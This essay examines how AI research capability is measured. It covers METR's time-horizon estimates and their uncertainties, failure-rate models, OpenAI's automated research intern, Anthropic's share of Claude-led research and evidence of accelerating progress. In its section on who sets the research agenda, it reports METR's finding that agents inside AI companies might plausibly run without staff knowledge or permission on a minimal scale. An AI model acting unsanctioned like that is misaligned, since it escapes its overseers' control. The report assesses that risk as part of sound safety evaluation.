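The table gives METR's estimates of the 50% horizon, mostly as rounded by the journalist Timothy B. Lee in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026). The last row comes from a secondary source, Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Model | Release | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
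| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added by METR in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, with signs of faster growth from 2024. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which uses a larger set of tasks, METR estimated the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. It later corrected a mistake in the fit, which lowered the estimated horizon for Opus 4.6 from about 14.5 hours to 12. Most of the recent estimates of the doubling time are close to four months.

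Estimates for the newest models are very uncertain because these models fail few tasks in the suite. The 95% interval for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours. The estimated horizon rose from 3 hours for GPT-5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6 in six months, doubling every three months. But the doubling time would be about eight months if the true value for Opus 4.6 was 5 hours, and about six weeks if it was 66 hours. When METR added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

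The pseudonymous ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested another source of error, the human completion times. METR treats each time as exact, although some are based on only a few attempts and the average leaves out people who failed. Accounting for failed attempts increases the estimated task times and raises the horizons by 28–47%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between one person and another would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

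The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This is expected, because if every task takes twice as long as METR thinks, every model's horizon doubles and the growth rate stays the same. An error that grows with task length would be more serious because it would also distort the trend. For instance, if METR gave its hardest tasks to its most skilled people, the measured times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test this.

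Equal multiples of human time may also not correspond to equal increases in difficulty for a model. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, but rose fairly steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. Much of the growth from GPT-4 to o1 fell within the 2-to-30-minute range, and the growth since then did not, so the later doublings probably represent more improvement than the earlier ones.

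### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Is there a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), proposed a simpler model of why success falls with length. Suppose an agent has the same chance of making a fatal mistake in every hour's worth of a task, measured in human time. Its chance of finishing then halves each time the task gets longer by *H*, in the way that a radioactive substance decays:

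$$P(t) = 2^{-t/H}$$

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the agent has a 4.2% chance of failing in each hour. The table compares this model with the earlier logistic curve, again with *b* set to 1.

| Task length in human time | Constant failure rate | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 84% | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 40 hours (one working week) | 18% | 29% |
| 160 hours (four working weeks) | 0.1% | 9% |

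The two curves nearly agree up to 16 hours, but at 160 hours they differ by a factor of about 90. Results on tasks of up to 16 hours can hardly show which curve is right, so they can't determine how an agent would do on a month of work. Both curves illustrate that an agent can succeed at half of its two-day tasks and still fail at most week-long ones.

With a 50% horizon of 16 hours, a constant failure rate also implies an 80% horizon of 5.2 hours, but Naam gives about 4 hours for Mythos Preview on METR's chart. The model therefore fails on more of the shorter tasks than a constant rate would predict. The true gap is probably larger, because 16 hours is only a lower bound for the 50% horizon and the predicted 80% horizon rises in proportion to it.

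One reason may be that some tasks are beyond a model whatever their length. In an example from METR, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50% chance of success on every task, at least one of six attempts would have succeeded on 98% of them. But more attempts wouldn't have helped with the tasks it always failed.

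The constant-rate model is even less suitable for forecasting research. It assumes that every mistake is fatal, but a researcher can find a bug and rerun the experiment. If checks caught three-quarters of an agent's otherwise fatal mistakes, its horizon in this model would rise from 16 hours to 64, and its chance of completing a 40-hour task would rise from 18% to 65%. Research projects also rarely end in a clear success or failure. A well-designed experiment that rules out the nearby-tokens pattern is still progress.

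In other ways, the model may overestimate how well agents do. It assigns the same risk to choosing a research question as to an hour of routine coding, though a poor question can spoil everything that follows. The agents that failed the week-long open questions did the engineering well and went wrong mainly in choosing and dropping ideas. A failure rate measured on tasks with a stated goal provides little information about how well agents make those choices.

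### Longer and more open tasks

METR replaced part of its evidence in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises *MIT Technology Review*'s account of the update. The new suite includes more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models are weaker at tasks that depend on judgment than at coding.

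Two of the new tasks are close to the subject of the earlier sections:

- Models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. They did not consider a single one useful.
- Models scored philosophical arguments, and did worse than people.

Designing an evaluation is much like working on an open research question, and good coding doesn't help if the design measures nothing of interest. But a useful design also has to suit METR's own needs, which a newcomer to the organisation might struggle with too.

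The difference between how models perform at coding and at judgment could come from how developers train them. Reinforcement learning requires a way to tell good outputs from bad ones. A program can check code and many mathematics answers within seconds, but it may take months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice.

Kapoor, who helped conceive the study of open research questions, welcomed the new tasks and said he wasn't surprised that models fell short on them. Epoch AI got a similar result with ordinary office work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including the two that score highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

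### OpenAI's research intern and its task records

Laboratories can observe agents on real research, which evaluators mostly can't. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an automated research intern. It defines this as a system that can, under human direction, do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition doesn't include choosing what to work on, and OpenAI said that people still set its research priorities.

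People had to intervene in more than half of the intern's successful 4-to-8-hour tasks, Help Net Security reported that month in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Counting only successes therefore overstates how much agents can do alone. An intervention might be a one-line answer to a question or a new choice of method, and these imply very different amounts of judgment by the agent.

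OpenAI's post also gave success rates for tasks of different lengths, month by month from January to July. Google DeepMind later published a similar chart for a single period, and OpenAI extended its own chart in November. Naam used these data to estimate 80% horizons on real work, and compared them with the horizons predicted from each company's model scores on Epoch's index.

| | OpenAI | Google |
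|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon on internal tasks | 16 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Predicted horizon divided by internal horizon | 33 | 41 |
| Implied prediction | About 9 hours | About 6 hours |

Naam had already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for unclear or impossible requests and for faults in the agents' tools. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than forecasts based on METR's chart would predict.

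Part of the gap arises because METR measures how long tasks take newcomers to a project, not experts on it. If an expert is ten times faster, a task that takes the expert 16 minutes would take a newcomer more than two and a half hours. The remaining gap, a factor of three or four, would then have to come from messier tasks and stricter judges. Staff also choose which tasks to give an agent. If they do the easy ones themselves, or hand over harder ones as models improve, the measured horizon could stay flat despite the improvement.

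The intern claim seems to contradict the 16-minute horizon because it concerns tasks that take several days. Under the two formulas above, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes corresponds to a 50% horizon of about an hour. Even on the logistic curve, which gives the higher success rate, an agent with that record would complete only about 4% of tasks that take three working days. An agent can still meet OpenAI's definition if the multi-day tasks are unusually well specified and a person corrects it along the way. In that case, the intern helps a researcher get more done in a day, and the 80% horizon is a better guide to what it can do unattended.

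### The share of research that Claude leads

Anthropic measures autonomy with an index, published in September 2026, of how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude takes the leading role and people supervise. The share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models to make the ratings.

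Claude could lead a larger share of the work without taking over anything that people used to lead. Suppose researchers lead 100 pieces of work a month, and Claude then leads 35 more that nobody would otherwise have had time for. Claude's share is now 26%, though people still lead 100. The extra work might be valuable, or it might be minor variations on existing experiments, so interpreting the share requires knowing how important the work was as well as how much there was.

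METR has since studied the effect on progress itself, spending 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and publishing its results on 5 November 2026. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR used Anthropic's internal version of Epoch's index, which combines many benchmark results into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). Overall, METR estimates that progress has about doubled in speed, though Rodriguez gives a range of 1.3 to 3 times.

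METR's best guess is that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of this speed-up, and it is confident that Anthropic did not get the speed-up by scaling its training runs faster. Rodriguez says that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the speed-up but couldn't explain why it has lasted.

Employees with access to Anthropic's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That figure is weak evidence because it comes from informal polls and interviews, but it is compatible with their work overall going about twice as fast. By Amdahl's law, if half of the work went 12 times as fast and the rest didn't change, the whole would go about 1.8 times as fast.

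Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found convincing from the public version. Critics have also questioned the evidence that remains:

- Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, whose author works at OpenAI but writes in a personal capacity, reports objections that Anthropic's spending on computing power is growing even faster than its models' capabilities.
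- Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. This doesn't directly contradict METR, because spending also pays for staff, data and the experiments that precede a training run.
- The trend depends partly on models the public has never seen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that public models alone would fit a single jump with the Mythos models and steady progress otherwise. He thinks the internal models rule this out.

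METR's result also covers only well-specified tasks. Like the recent rise in compute multipliers, it is therefore not evidence that models have become better at choosing research questions.

### Who sets the research agenda

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May, assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It mainly examined whether agents inside these companies might start running without the staff's knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June summarises the answer as plausibly yes, on a minimal scale. The risk report found no evidence that any of the four companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

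The assessment covered 16 February to 16 March, when Claude led very little of Anthropic's research by the company's own index. By August, Claude led about a quarter of it, so the report is out of date on how much work companies delegate. Its account of who makes the decisions seems to have remained more accurate. In September, OpenAI said that people set the priorities for its intern. METR's November study found that Anthropic's researchers were still in control and got most of the speed-up by using models as research assistants.

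That may not last, since METR also saw "some signs that fully autonomous contributions will play a larger role soon". Anthropic has set a threshold at which AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one, and plans stronger security and monitoring before reaching it. In its August risk report, Anthropic judged that its models had not reached the threshold. A few days before METR's study came out, the company told prospective investors that it might reach the threshold imminently, and Ajeya Cotra of METR thinks it already has.

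A company could cross this threshold while people still chose every research question, because the definition concerns the speed of progress, not who directs it. Whether progress could keep accelerating in that way depends on how soon human judgment becomes the limit. METR found no evidence of a significant bottleneck at Anthropic, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of individual bottlenecks, so outside researchers can't see whether METR counted the choice of experiments among them or how it would have recognised such a limit.
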